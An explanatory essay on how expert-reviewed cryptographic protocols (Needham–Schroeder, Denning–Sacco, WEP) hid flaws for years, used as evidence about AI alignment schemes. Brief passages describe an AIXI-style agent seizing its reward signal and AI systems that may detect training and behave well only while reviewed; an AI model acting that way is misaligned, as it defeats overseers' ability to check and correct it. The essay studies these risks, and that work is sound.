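# Long-hidden flaws in expert-reviewed cryptography as evidence about AI alignment schemes

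## The argument from broken cryptography, and the terms it needs

Cryptography is the design of methods for keeping messages secret, and for proving who sent them, when somebody is trying to defeat those methods. Most modern designs are public and specialists attack them, but some that looked sound for years turned out to be broken. One early example is Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco's three-message method for distributing secret keys. In the last message, one computer, called Alice, sends a second, called Bob, a signed note containing a new key, encrypted so that only Bob can read it. Because the note doesn't name its intended recipient, Bob can decrypt it, encrypt the signed note again for a third party, Charlie, and impersonate Alice. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper from Cambridge, Anderson and Needham date the design to 1982 and Martín Abadi's discovery of the flaw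 to 1994.

Some people who worry about advanced AI take cases like this as a warning about alignment schemes, meaning proposed methods for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, or for checking that it does. If twelve years can go by before anyone notices a missing name in a three-message design, then a method for controlling a very capable machine might also look fine to its reviewers and be wrong. In steps:

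1. Experts searched these cryptographic designs for flaws.
2. Serious flaws survived the search for years.
3. Alignment schemes get no better review than those designs got, and they may have to hold against a capable adversary.
4. So an alignment scheme that has survived review may still have a serious flaw, and the flaw may stay hidden for years.

The first two steps are historical claims that need separate evidence in each case. "Experts searched" can mean a decade of sustained attack or a few people reading a paper. Anderson and Needham don't record who examined the Denning–Sacco design between 1982 and 1994, so even there the amount of expert review (specialists examining a public design and trying to break it) is a guess. Few specialists are available for such review. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can break cryptographic designs, describes such work as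 so far limited to a small community of human experts, and *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) likewise treats specialist attention as scarce.

Nobody seems to have published this exact inference with numbers. The closest is *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment. It repeats the cryptographers' maxim that only years of analysis by the best people in the field can show that an algorithm is hard to break, and it calls for AI safety schemes in particular to go to outside experts. It also compares a powerful AI's search for high-scoring options with an attacker's search for holes. Wei Dai's *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics*, from 2025, adds that alignment rarely allows the "clean attacks" that settle arguments in cryptography. The rest of the argument is reconstructed, namely the unqualified claim that alignment schemes get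 no better review and the inference from the first three steps to the fourth.

### Keys, nonces and hashes

Encryption turns a readable message into one that makes no sense without a key, which is a string of digits. With a *shared key*, the same string encrypts and decrypts the message. One of Britain's largest banks used a shared key to encrypt each customer's PIN, and wrote the result on the card's magnetic strip. It gave its cash machines a copy of the key so that they could check PINs at night, while the mainframes were busy with other work.

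*Public-key* encryption gives each party two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. A newspaper can print its public key on the front page, and a source who has never met anyone there can then write to it in secret. In RSA, the best-known public-key system, the keys also work in reverse. The holder applies the private key to a message to produce a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can check. The usual way to confirm that the key listed under Alice's name is really hers is a certificate, a statement of her name and key signed by a party everyone trusts.

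A *nonce* is a random number that a party uses once. For example, a login screen might show a seven-digit nonce. The user types it into a small calculator along with her PIN, and the calculator encrypts the two under a stored key. The first seven digits of the result are her password for this session. Tomorrow's nonce will be different, so an eavesdropper who recorded today's password can't use it to log in then.

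A *hash function* condenses an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and it should be infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. The hash function MD5 turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 32 characters beginning 9e107d9d. With a full stop added, the sentence gives 32 characters beginning e4d909c2. People usually sign a document's hash instead of the document itself, so if someone finds two documents with the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

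### Where a flaw can sit

Ciphers, hash functions and signature algorithms are *primitives*, the basic building blocks of cryptography. A *protocol* is a fixed sequence of messages that uses primitives to reach a goal, such as proving identity or agreeing on a key. An *implementation* is the code or hardware that carries out the protocol.

The bank's cash machines had a flaw in their protocol, though nobody broke the cipher. The encrypted PIN was genuine but not tied to an account, so a criminal with a card-encoding machine was able to change the account number on his own card to somebody else's, type his own PIN, and withdraw the other person's money. *Cryptography is Hard* (2015) gives an example of an implementation flaw in Kerberos, a system for logging on across a network. Critics found flaws in its detailed specifications, and when the developers fixed them, one of the fixes in the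 code introduced a different and more serious bug.

A broken primitive does the most widespread damage because, as *CryptanalysisBench* points out, a single break affects every system that uses the primitive and may also expose old messages. But attackers usually get in by other means. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which design and management blunders caused the great majority of actual security failures. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list widely deployed protocols that attacks defeated years later without breaking any cipher.

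Whether something counts as a flaw depends on the *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see, do and know. *Cryptography is Hard* describes the common threat model for networks as handing every message to your enemy for delivery. He can discard it, copy it, deliver it twice, or make up new messages from pieces of old ones, and he may have taken over some of the computers involved, but he can't break the encryption. A threat model can miss attacks by assuming too weak an attacker. When a satellite television customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent a signal that made the decoder disable the customer's smartcard. Hackers replaced a chip in the decoder to block the signal. A review that assumed the decoder would work as designed would not find this attack, however carefully it checked the rest of the system.

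A *security proof* is a mathematical argument that breaking a design, within a stated threat model, would require solving a problem that experts believe to be hard. An encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 has a short one. The scheme uses a number $N$ that is the product of two large secret primes. The sender encrypts a number $m$ by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by $N$, so reading the message means finding square roots modulo $N$. Someone with a machine that could do that could pick a random $r$, square it, and give the machine the remainder. That remainder has four square roots and doesn't reveal which of them was $r$, so half the time the machine returns an $s$ that is neither $r$ nor $N-r$. In that case the greatest common divisor of $s-r$ and $N$ is one of the secret primes. With $N=77$ and $r=10$, the remainder is 23; if the machine returns 45,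 the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. So anyone who can read these messages can factor $N$, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer.

The proof covers an attacker who only listens. An attacker who can get Bob to decrypt chosen numbers and reveal the answers can use Bob in place of the machine, and the same calculation then yields Bob's private key.

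### Why a few messages are hard to get right

"Programming Satan's Computer," by Anderson and Needham, argues that a protocol of two to five messages is harder to write than an ordinary five-line program. An ordinary program runs on a machine that is at worst unreliable, while a protocol runs on a network controlled by an opponent who chooses when and how things go wrong. Testing helps little, because a flawed protocol works normally until someone attacks it. In a 1978 paper, in a passage that Shmatikov quotes, Needham and Michael Schroeder warned of "extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation." One of the protocols in that paper had a flaw that lasted 17 years.

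Even a protocol with only two messages can be flawed. In the Wide Mouthed Frog protocol, Alice picks a key for a session with Bob and sends it, with a timestamp and Bob's name, to Sam, a server they both trust. Sam forwards the key to Bob with Alice's name and a new timestamp, and Bob accepts it only if the timestamp is recent. Sam encrypts each message under a long-term key he shares with the recipient. Charlie, who controls the network, can record Sam's message and send it back to Sam as though Bob were asking for a session with Alice. Sam then sends the key out again with the current time, and Charlie can repeat this indefinitely. He can therefore keep the session key from expiring until, say, he steals the smartcard that holds Alice's or Bob's long-term key. He can then use the card to decrypt a refreshed message and recover the session key, even if Alice and Bob have destroyed their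 own copies.

In the Denning–Sacco design the trouble is in the third message:

$$A \rightarrow B:\quad C_A,\; C_B,\; \{\{T_A, K_{AB}\}_{K_A^{-1}}\}_{K_B}$$

Here $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the two parties' certificates, $T_A$ is the time and $K_{AB}$ is the new key. The inner braces are Alice's signature, made with her private key $K_A^{-1}$, and the outer braces are encryption under Bob's public key $K_B$. Alice signs only the time and the key, with no names, so Bob can remove the outer encryption, re-encrypt the signed message under Charlie's public key and send it to Charlie. Charlie then has Alice's genuine signature on a key that Bob also knows, and Bob can impersonate Alice to him for as long as $T_A$ remains valid.

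A five-message protocol by Woo and Lam is perhaps the most instructive example, because an expert repaired it and the repair wasn't enough. Alice wants to log on to Bob's machine, but she shares a key only with Sam. Bob sends her a nonce, she encrypts it under her key, Bob forwards the result to Sam, and Sam decrypts it and returns the nonce to Bob. Only timing connects Sam's answer to Bob's question, so Charlie can log on at about the same time as Alice and swap Sam's two answers. Needham, writing with Abadi in 1994, proposed putting Alice's name into Sam's answer. By 1995 he and Anderson had pointed out that Charlie could still lure Alice into logging on to his own machine, open a session with Bob in her name, and get her to answer Bob's challenge, so their next version includes Bob's name too.

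Anderson and Needham attribute much of this to designers leaving out names to shorten the encrypted parts of their messages and save computation. They offer eleven rules of thumb against such mistakes but admit that the list is incomplete. A reviewer can check a protocol for known kinds of error, but new kinds occasionally appear.

### What an alignment scheme looks like

The most familiar alignment scheme is training on human ratings, which AI companies use for their chatbots. People compare two answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns from many such marks to predict which answers people will prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. A flaw in the scheme would be any systematic difference between those answers and the true, useful answers the developers want, such as a bias towards confident errors that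 raters can't check.

Debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, is meant for questions that a human can't judge directly. Two AI systems take opposite sides and attack each other's arguments in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge can supervise systems that know more than she does. A flaw in debate might be a class of questions on which the dishonest side reliably wins.

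Arbital describes something close to a published break in AI alignment. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that maximises a reward signal, and Hutter imagined that its makers would steer it by controlling the signal. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing the signal, which it would do without any part of the design malfunctioning.

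The "capable adversary" of the third step could be an outsider who tries to persuade a model to act against its training, or who tampers with it, but it could also be the AI system itself. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) cites early evidence that sufficiently advanced systems may reason about whether they are in training and respond accordingly. If so, a reviewer may see good behaviour that stops when the review ends. Developers can combine several schemes in the hope that one catches what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the schemes fail together, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines for a selection of current techniques.

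### Three dates

"The flaw lasted for years" is ambiguous, so each case needs three dates: when the designers published the design, when someone first publicly described the flaw that broke it, and when people stopped using the design or a standards body removed it. The *time to discovery* is the number of years from the first date to the second, and the *time to withdrawal* is the number from the second to the third. For Denning–Sacco, the time to discovery is twelve years, according to Anderson and Needham's dates.

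The second interval can be longer than the first. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) notes that weaknesses in MD5 were public in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020. Choosing the middle date takes some judgement, because a first weakness and a working attack can be eight years apart.

Only broken designs have a time to discovery, so those times can't show how common breaks are. The *known failure rate* is the share of designs in a defined group that have a published break by a given date. It can't fall as the date moves forward.

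Time to discovery runs until someone describes the flaw in public, even if someone else found it earlier and kept it secret. It measures how long a broken design could look sound to the people relying on it, and a secret discovery doesn't change how it looks to them. The dates of private discoveries are also mostly unknowable. In the cash machine case, a criminal worked out the trick on an unrecorded date and taught it to others. The trick became public through at least two criminal trials and the bad press that followed, and only then did the bank start checking every withdrawal online. Discovery dates from that exposure. If a flaw's time to discovery is ten years, an attacker may have been using it for nine of them.

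## The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, 1978 to 1995

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) presented two protocols meant to let two computers on a network verify each other's identity, one using shared keys and the other using public keys. Both turned out to have problems, but the flaw in the public-key protocol went undiscovered for 17 years.

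That protocol has seven steps. Four of them only fetch public keys from a server, and computers that already hold each other's keys can skip them. Three messages remain:

$$
\begin{aligned}
1.\quad A \rightarrow B &:\; \{N_A,\, A\}_{K_B}\\
2.\quad B \rightarrow A &:\; \{N_A,\, N_B\}_{K_A}\\
3.\quad A \rightarrow B &:\; \{N_B\}_{K_B}
\end{aligned}
$$

Alice makes up a nonce $N_A$ and sends it to Bob with her name, encrypted under his public key. Bob can't tell from this whether Alice sent it, because anyone can write her name and encrypt it under his key. He replies with $N_A$ and a new nonce, $N_B$, both encrypted under her key. Alice should conclude that she has reached Bob, since only he could have read $N_A$, and that his reply is recent, since she has only just made $N_A$ up. She returns $N_B$, and Bob should draw the same conclusions about her. They also now share two numbers that nobody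 else should know.

Anyone can encrypt a message to Bob, so he needs a way to tell Alice's later messages from forgeries. Needham and Schroeder suggested that she sign each one with her private key or, as an "equivalent safeguard", number her messages starting from one of the secret nonces.

### Lowe's attack

In a three-page note from Oxford, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) considered an attacker who controls the network and is also an ordinary user of it. This attacker, here called Charlie (Lowe calls him $I$, for intruder), has his own public key, and other users sometimes open sessions with him. He can't guess nonces or read messages encrypted under other people's keys.

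The attack starts when Alice opens a session with Charlie, who uses her first message to open a second session with Bob in her name. Below, $C(A)$ is Charlie posing as Alice, and the primes mark messages in the session with Bob.

$$
\begin{aligned}
1.\quad A \rightarrow C &:\; \{N_A,\, A\}_{K_C}\\
1'.\quad C(A) \rightarrow B &:\; \{N_A,\, A\}_{K_B}\\
2'.\quad B \rightarrow C(A) &:\; \{N_A,\, N_B\}_{K_A}\\
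2.\quad C \rightarrow A &:\; \{N_A,\, N_B\}_{K_A}\\
3.\quad A \rightarrow C &:\; \{N_B\}_{K_C}\\
3'.\quad C(A) \rightarrow B &:\; \{N_B\}_{K_B}
\end{aligned}
$$

Charlie decrypts Alice's opening message, which is addressed to him, and encrypts the contents again for Bob (1′). To Bob this looks like a normal request from Alice, so he replies to her (2′). Charlie intercepts the reply and can't decrypt it, but it has the form Alice expects from him, her own nonce followed by a new one, so he forwards it to her (2). Alice finds $N_A$ inside, takes $N_B$ for Charlie's nonce, and sends it back encrypted with his public key (3). Charlie can now read $N_B$ and passes it to Bob (3′), who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

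Alice has followed the protocol throughout, and she is right that she is in a session with Charlie. Bob is the one with a false belief. If Bob is a bank, Lowe points out, Charlie can go on to send

$$C(A) \rightarrow B:\; \{N_A,\, N_B,\, \text{“Transfer £1000 from my account to } C\text{'s”}\}_{K_B}$$

and as far as Bob knows, only Alice could have included both nonces. Had Alice and Bob chosen signatures for their later messages, Charlie could not have written this one, though he could still have passed on to Bob anything that Alice signed for him. So the two safeguards of 1978 weren't equivalent if a user could cheat.

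*Cryptography is Hard* explains that Charlie may be an honest user whose computer an attacker has broken into. If Bob is Alice's mail server, the attacker can then read all her mail.

The repair is to put Bob's name in the second message:

$$2.\quad B \rightarrow A:\; \{B,\, N_A,\, N_B\}_{K_A}$$

Charlie can still forward this to Alice, but she expects his name and finds Bob's, so she stops. Charlie can't change the name because he can't decrypt the message.

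Lowe presented the repair as an instance of a rule from Abadi and Needham's *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (1994): if a message's meaning depends on who somebody is, the message should name that person. They called the rule obvious and simple but commonly ignored, and illustrated it with three designs, all by other people. Needham had applied the same idea himself in 1978. In the shared-key protocol, the server's reply to Alice includes Bob's name, and Needham and Schroeder explained that without it an intruder could get her talking to somebody else. In the public-key protocol, the server names the owner of each key it sends out, but Bob's own reply contains no name.

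### What the 1989 logic had established

Six years before Lowe's note, *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) had analysed this protocol formally and derived roughly the result its designers wanted. Its method, later called BAN logic, tracks what each honest party may believe as messages arrive. The analyst translates each message into a statement, lists everyone's initial beliefs, and applies rules of inference.

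Two rules matter here. Write $Q \overset{Y}{\rightleftharpoons} P$ for "only $P$ and $Q$, and perhaps people they trust, know the secret $Y$", and $\langle X\rangle_Y$ for a statement $X$ sent together with $Y$ as proof of who sent it. Then:

$$
\frac{P \text{ believes } Q \overset{Y}{\rightleftharpoons} P \qquad P \text{ sees } \langle X\rangle_Y}{P \text{ believes } Q \text{ said } X}
$$

$$
\frac{P \text{ believes } X \text{ is fresh} \qquad P \text{ believes } Q \text{ said } X}{P \text{ believes } Q \text{ believes } X}
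$$

$X$ is "fresh" if nobody sent it before the current run of the protocol. So a secret identifies the speaker, and freshness shows that the speaker still holds the belief.

The trouble starts with the translation of Alice's last message, which is only $N_B$, encrypted for Bob. Burrows and colleagues translated it as a statement by Alice that $N_A$ is a secret between her and Bob and that Bob believes $N_B$ is too. In their translation, $N_B$ also serves as proof that the statement came from her. They added this content because they reasoned that she would not have sent the message unless she believed it. They also assumed that Bob initially believes $N_B$ is a secret between him and Alice. With those inputs, it follows from the rules that Bob ends up believing that Alice believes $N_A$ is their secret.

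In Lowe's attack Bob ends up believing this, but it is false, because Alice thinks she shares $N_A$ with Charlie. Both inputs to the analysis were wrong. Alice gives $N_B$ away to Charlie, so it isn't a secret between her and Bob, and her last message had nothing to do with Bob. The initial belief that $N_B$ was secret is the more serious problem, because a protocol like this should establish that the nonce stays secret, and the analysis assumed it.

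Lowe's longer 1996 paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, called the 1989 result "an incorrect proof" in passing, without saying which step he objected to. That is a little harsh, because Burrows and colleagues had warned near the start that they made no attempt to deal with an untrustworthy participant, and later that none of their protocols dealt with malice by one of the parties. *Cryptography is Hard* more accurately describes the proof system as too weak to detect this kind of attack. Still, the part about this protocol doesn't repeat the warning, so someone who turned straight to it would have seen a derivation that assumed honest participants without saying so. Designs from much later, including OCB2 and WPA2, also broke despite security proofs.

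The 1989 analysis did find one real weakness. The derivation required assuming that the server's messages containing public keys were fresh, an assumption described in the paper as surprising. Denning and Sacco had raised the same problem in 1981. Alice cannot tell whether the key she receives for Bob is current, so an intruder who has stolen one of Bob's old private keys can replay the server's old message. Adding timestamps to the server's messages prevents this.

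Denning and Sacco had found a similar flaw in the shared-key protocol, and Clark's *Attacking Authentication Protocols* (1996) sets out the steps. An intruder records the message that delivers a session key to Bob, later recovers the key, and then sends Bob the recording. Bob accepts the old key as new and issues a challenge encrypted under it, which the intruder can answer. Schroeder, Gifford and Needham responded to the criticism in *Authentication Revisited* and offered a solution. (Denning and Sacco's 1981 paper also contained a flawed three-message design of their own, which Anderson and Needham date to 1982.) By 1989, experts knew to check for old keys and found the problem when they checked the public-key protocol, but they were not checking for a dishonest partner.

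### Searching a small system, and then all of them

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated condition. Lowe used one called FDR, which takes descriptions written in CSP, a notation for processes that run at the same time and exchange messages. People had already used FDR on communications protocols, distributed databases and puzzles.

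Lowe described a small network with one initiator, $A$, one responder, $B$, and an intruder. $A$ and $B$ each have a single nonce and follow the protocol. The intruder has a name, a key pair and a nonce of his own. He can overhear or block any message, decrypt messages encrypted under his public key, compose new messages from nonces he knows, and replay messages he can't read. His state consists of the nonces he knows and the encrypted messages he has collected but couldn't decrypt. With so few names, keys and nonces, there are finitely many states, so the search can finish.

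FDR also needs a definition of failure, and Lowe supplied two conditions:

- $A$ may complete a session with $B$ only if $B$ has taken part in a run with $A$.
- $B$ may complete a session with $A$ only if $A$ has started a run with $B$.

The original protocol meets the first condition, so Alice can rely on having reached Bob, but it fails the second. FDR's counterexample has eight events: Alice's request to talk to the intruder, the start of her run with him, and the six messages of the attack. Bob then accepts a session with Alice, although she never tried to reach him. Lowe reported that such checks typically took less than two minutes.

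With Bob's name added to the second message, FDR found no attack in the same small network. But a real network has many users who run many sessions at once, sometimes as initiator and sometimes as responder. Paulson (2021), in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*, a text that dates from 2001, complains that model checkers in general find attacks quickly but need drastic simplifications to keep the number of states small. To cover larger networks, Lowe proved by hand that any attack on one running the repaired protocol would imply an attack on the small one.

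The proof depends on how an intruder can answer a challenge that he can't read. He has to send the encrypted part, unopened, as the same-numbered message in another run, and then get what he needs from a later message in that run. Suppose Charlie is posing as Alice and receives Bob's challenge, $\{N_A, N_B, B\}_{K_A}$. Only Alice can decrypt it, so Charlie has to send it to her as the second message of a run that she started. She will answer only if she is expecting Bob's name, which means that she started the run with Bob. Charlie has therefore only been relaying their messages, and Bob is right about whom he is talking to.

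The other possibility is that Charlie poses as Bob to deceive Alice. By similar reasoning, that attack needs only two runs, which fit within the small network FDR had already searched. Extra intruders don't help either, because any attack that uses several would still work if they all shared one name and key.

Lowe's proof treats encryption as a sealed box, and he warned that it fails if someone can split an encrypted message into pieces that are themselves valid, as one common method of encrypting long messages sometimes allows. The proof also assumes that nobody mistakes a block from one message for a block from another. Clark describes attacks on other protocols that rely on such mistakes, for example by getting a computer to accept a nonce as a key.

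Lowe's papers don't establish whether he or FDR, an automated analyser, found the flaw first. The 1995 note that announced the attack doesn't mention FDR. The 1996 paper describes using FDR "to discover an attack", but adds that the attack had already appeared in the earlier note. FDR may well have found it first, as the usual story has it, or Lowe may have spotted it himself and then shown that FDR could find it. *Cryptography is Hard* describes Lowe feeding the protocol to an analyser he had developed himself, but FDR was an existing tool with a commercial manual from 1993.

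The search was quick once Lowe had decided what to search for. He had to give the intruder an account on the network, because the first of the eight events can't happen without one, and he had to state exactly what Bob was entitled to conclude.

### Whether it was a flaw in 1978

That account is disputed. Paulson, in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, recalls that Needham, whom he knew, was "jolly annoyed" by Lowe's result, as were other senior researchers. The 1978 paper gives its intruder control of every communication path but doesn't make him a user. The threat model that Dolev and Yao published five years later, which has since become standard, assumes that the enemy may also be a user. Lowe's attack is impossible under the weaker 1978 assumptions, so in Paulson's view the protocol did what its designers intended, and almost nobody noticed that they had stated their assumptions.

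The 1978 text gives this view some support, though less than Paulson suggests. He relies partly on Needham and Schroeder's remark that they were serving "principals that choose to communicate securely." In context, the remark seems to be about whether users choose secure communication, not whether they are honest. The next sentence explains that Needham and Schroeder hadn't considered how to force everyone to communicate securely, or how to stop particular parties from communicating.

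Elsewhere, Needham and Schroeder allow for dishonest users. They want Alice to be sure that she hasn't received "the public key of some miscreant", and their signature scheme has to work even if the sender later disowns a message or the recipient tries to alter it. But they never say whether the three-message exchange has to withstand a dishonest user. Moreover, the attack harms Alice and Bob even though both had chosen to communicate securely.

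In 1994, a year before Lowe found the same kind of flaw in Needham's own protocol, Needham and Abadi wrote of the "dramatic consequences" of the missing name in the Denning–Sacco design. That omission also matters only if a legitimate user cheats, yet Needham counted it as a flaw, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint.

Some of the disagreement is about what authentication means. In *What Do We Mean by Entity Authentication* (1996), Gollmann argued that protocol design is error-prone partly because people describe their aims in the language of human encounters and then build systems that pass messages. "Bob knows he is talking to Alice" is one such aim. During Lowe's attack, Alice is online and produces the answer to Bob's challenge, but she thinks she is answering Charlie. Bob therefore has authentication if it means that Alice is present and responding, but not if it means that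 she intends to talk to him, which Lowe's second condition requires.

In *Two Facets of Authentication*, Abadi (1998) drew a related distinction between authenticating someone to hold her responsible and authenticating her to give her credit, and noted that some protocols are adequate for only one. A bank that takes £1000 from Alice's account, for example, is holding her responsible.

The 1978 design is probably best described as underspecified, and as clearly flawed by the standard that Dolev and Yao had published by 1983. On that reading, the flaw lasted 12 years instead of 17. Burrows and colleagues cite Dolev and Yao, so at least some of the reviewers knew of their work. The kind of failure matters for the argument about alignment schemes because reviewers who miss an error in a calculation might find it with more time, but they can check indefinitely without finding an attack by a kind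 of attacker their threat model leaves out.

### Who had examined it

The record of expert review is thin. Needham and Schroeder thanked eight people by name for careful comments on drafts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA. Denning and Sacco published their criticism in 1981. Burrows and Abadi worked through the protocol with Needham for the 1989 paper. That makes twelve named people besides the two designers, only four of whom published an analysis. Many others must have read such a well-known paper, but nobody counted them or recorded how carefully they examined the protocol.

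The shared-key protocol probably drew more attention than the public-key one. According to Burrows and colleagues, many later protocols derived from it, including Kerberos, and in 1983 Bauer, Berson and Feiertag published another weakness in it. An intruder who steals Alice's long-term key can use it to collect session keys for many other users, and those session keys keep working after Alice changes her long-term key. These accounts include no example of a deployed system that ran the public-key protocol, so we can't measure how long one took to be withdrawn.

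The 17 years before the attack was published are a poor measure of how much effort experts put in. The record consists of comments on a draft, one criticism about old keys, and one formal analysis that excluded dishonest participants. The case is better evidence that expertise alone wasn't enough. Needham co-wrote the protocol, the 1989 analysis and the 1994 naming rule, but Lowe published the attack.

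## WEP, the first Wi-Fi encryption standard

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) came from a committee that designed networks, whereas several of the few named people who checked the Needham–Schroeder protocol were security specialists. WEP was part of the original Wi-Fi standard, 802.11, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) ratified in 1997, and was meant to make a radio link about as private as a cable. By the end of 2001, researchers had published ways to read WEP traffic, alter it and recover the secret key.

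### How WEP encrypted a packet

Most WEP networks had a single secret key, $k$, which every laptop shared with the access point, the base station that linked them to the wired network. The standard key was 40 bits long, though some manufacturers sold a 104-bit version. To send a packet of data, $M$, a laptop went through four steps:

1. It computed a 32-bit checksum, $c(M)$, with a formula called CRC-32, and attached it to the data.
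2. It chose a 24-bit packet number, $v$ (engineers call this an initialisation vector), and put it in front of the secret key. It fed the two into RC4, a cipher that stretches a short key into a long, random-looking *keystream*.
3. It combined the data and checksum with the keystream by XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ.
4. It sent the packet number, unencrypted, followed by the result:

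$$C = \langle M, c(M)\rangle \oplus \mathrm{RC4}(v,k)$$

XORing with the same string twice restores the original, so the access point read $v$ from the packet, generated the same keystream, and XORed it with $C$ to recover the data. The access point discarded the packet if the checksum didn't match.

### Repeated packet numbers

The packet number was supposed to give every packet a different keystream. In July 2001, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, set out what happens when two packets have the same number. An eavesdropper XORs them and the keystream cancels:

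$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two unencrypted packets. If he knows one, he can read the other. If he knows neither, he can often work out both, because few pairs of meaningful texts give that XOR. He can also arrange to know one by emailing somebody on the network and waiting for her to download the message.

There are $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, packet numbers. If laptops choose them at random, the chance of having had no repeat after $n$ packets is about $e^{-n^2/2^{25}}$, which falls to one half at roughly 4,800 packets. A network running flat out at 11 megabits per second sends that many 1,500-byte packets in about five seconds. Counting upwards from zero postpones the first repeat until the numbers run out, but that isn't long either. Borisov and colleagues, in *Security of the WEP algorithm*, did the sum for the same network:

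$$\frac{1500 \times 8}{11 \times 10^6} \times 2^{24} \approx 18{,}000 \text{ seconds, or 5 hours}$$

In practice, repeats came sooner. The wireless cards that Borisov and colleagues examined reset the packet number to zero whenever someone plugged them in, so a network whose users shared one key kept reusing the low numbers. The standard didn't require laptops to change the number between packets. A longer secret key didn't help, because an attacker could still build a table of keystreams, one for each packet number, and use it to decrypt everything. The full table would take up about 24 gigabytes.

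### A checksum that an attacker can correct

CRC-32 is good at catching accidental errors, such as those that radio interference causes. But it is linear, meaning that $c(x \oplus y) = c(x) \oplus c(y)$, and that makes it useless against deliberate changes. Suppose an attacker wants to flip certain bits of a packet he can't read. He writes a string $\Delta$ with a 1 in each position he wants to flip, computes its checksum, and XORs both into the encrypted packet:

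$$C \oplus \langle \Delta, c(\Delta)\rangle = \mathrm{RC4}(v,k) \oplus \langle M \oplus \Delta,\; c(M \oplus \Delta)\rangle$$

The right-hand side is a correct encryption of the altered packet, checksum included, so the access point accepts it.

An attacker can use this to read messages as well as change them. The destination address of a packet is usually easy to guess. He flips the bits that turn it into the address of his own machine, and the access point then decrypts the packet and forwards it to him over the internet. (He also has to fix a second checksum in the packet's header, and Borisov and colleagues give three ways of doing so.)

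The checksum didn't depend on the secret key either, so anyone who knew the full contents of one packet could work out its keystream and use it to encrypt their own packets. They could reuse that keystream indefinitely because receivers had to accept repeated packet numbers. WEP's optional login procedure supplied a suitable packet. The access point sent the laptop a random 128-byte challenge unencrypted, and the laptop sent it back encrypted. An eavesdropper could XOR the two to get a keystream that would answer every later challenge.

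### Related keys

Each packet's RC4 key was a public number followed by a secret that stayed the same. An eavesdropper could collect packets encrypted under thousands of keys that differed only in the part they knew. In 2001, Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir's *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* showed that RC4 is completely insecure when used this way, because the first byte of the keystream leaks bytes of the secret.

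RC4 begins with a table $S$ holding the numbers 0 to 255 in order and shuffles it with 256 swaps. Swap $i$ exchanges entry $i$ with entry $j$, where $j$ starts at zero and increases before each swap by $S[i]$ plus the next byte of the key, wrapping round at 256. The first three key bytes are the packet number, so an eavesdropper can carry out the first three swaps.

Suppose the packet number consists of the bytes 3, 255 and 7. After three swaps, $S[0]=3$, $S[1]=0$, $S[3]=1$ and $j=12$. The fourth swap uses the first secret byte, $K$. It moves $j$ to $13+K$ and puts the number from that position, nearly always $13+K$ itself, into entry 3. The other 252 swaps leave entries 0, 1 and 3 unchanged about 5% of the time. When they do, RC4 outputs entry 3 as the first byte of keystream. Packets begin with a predictable header, so the eavesdropper can recover this byte by XORing the header's first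 byte with the first encrypted byte. He then subtracts 13 to get $K$.

The other 95% of the time he gets something close to a random number. But across a hundred packets of this kind, whatever their third byte, the right value of $K$ should come up about five times and a typical wrong one not at all. Packet numbers beginning 4, 255 then give him the second secret byte, and so on. Each byte takes about the same effort, so recovering the 13 bytes of the 104-bit key takes less than three times as long as recovering the five bytes of the 40-bit key. *Attacks on RC4 and WEP*, by Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir, accordingly describes the time as growing linearly with the length of the key. Trying every possible key would take $2^{64}$ times as long for the 104-bit key as for the 40-bit key.

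### Who looked at it before 1997

WEP began as a proposal from Apple. In *The RT Data Confidentiality Algorithm*, Lynn (1994) aimed for the minimum acceptable level of security in a form that the US government would allow companies to export. To save computation, he suggested using one keystream for several packets, and conceded that this "lessens the security somewhat." He greatly underestimated the danger, since reusing a keystream lets an eavesdropper compute the XOR of the unencrypted packets.

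RC4 was then a trade secret of RSA Data Security. IEEE 802.11's *WEP*, a revised proposal from November 1994, replaced it with code from an internet posting whose author claimed it was equivalent to RC4. The evidence for the code's security was unspecified analysis by "the Internet security community."

In January 1995 a subgroup of the committee spent part of an afternoon on WEP. *MAC Subgroup Minutes* (Fischer, 1995) lists eleven people at the start and a few more later. Lynn told them that 40 bits was the longest key the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, would accept for quick export approval. The group agreed that a 24-bit packet number was a bad idea, but their reason was that it would misalign the data in the packet. A straw poll favoured 32 bits by three votes to one, with many people not voting. Fischer suggested considering alternatives to CRC-32, and the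 subgroup left the choice open. The eventual standard used a 24-bit packet number and CRC-32.

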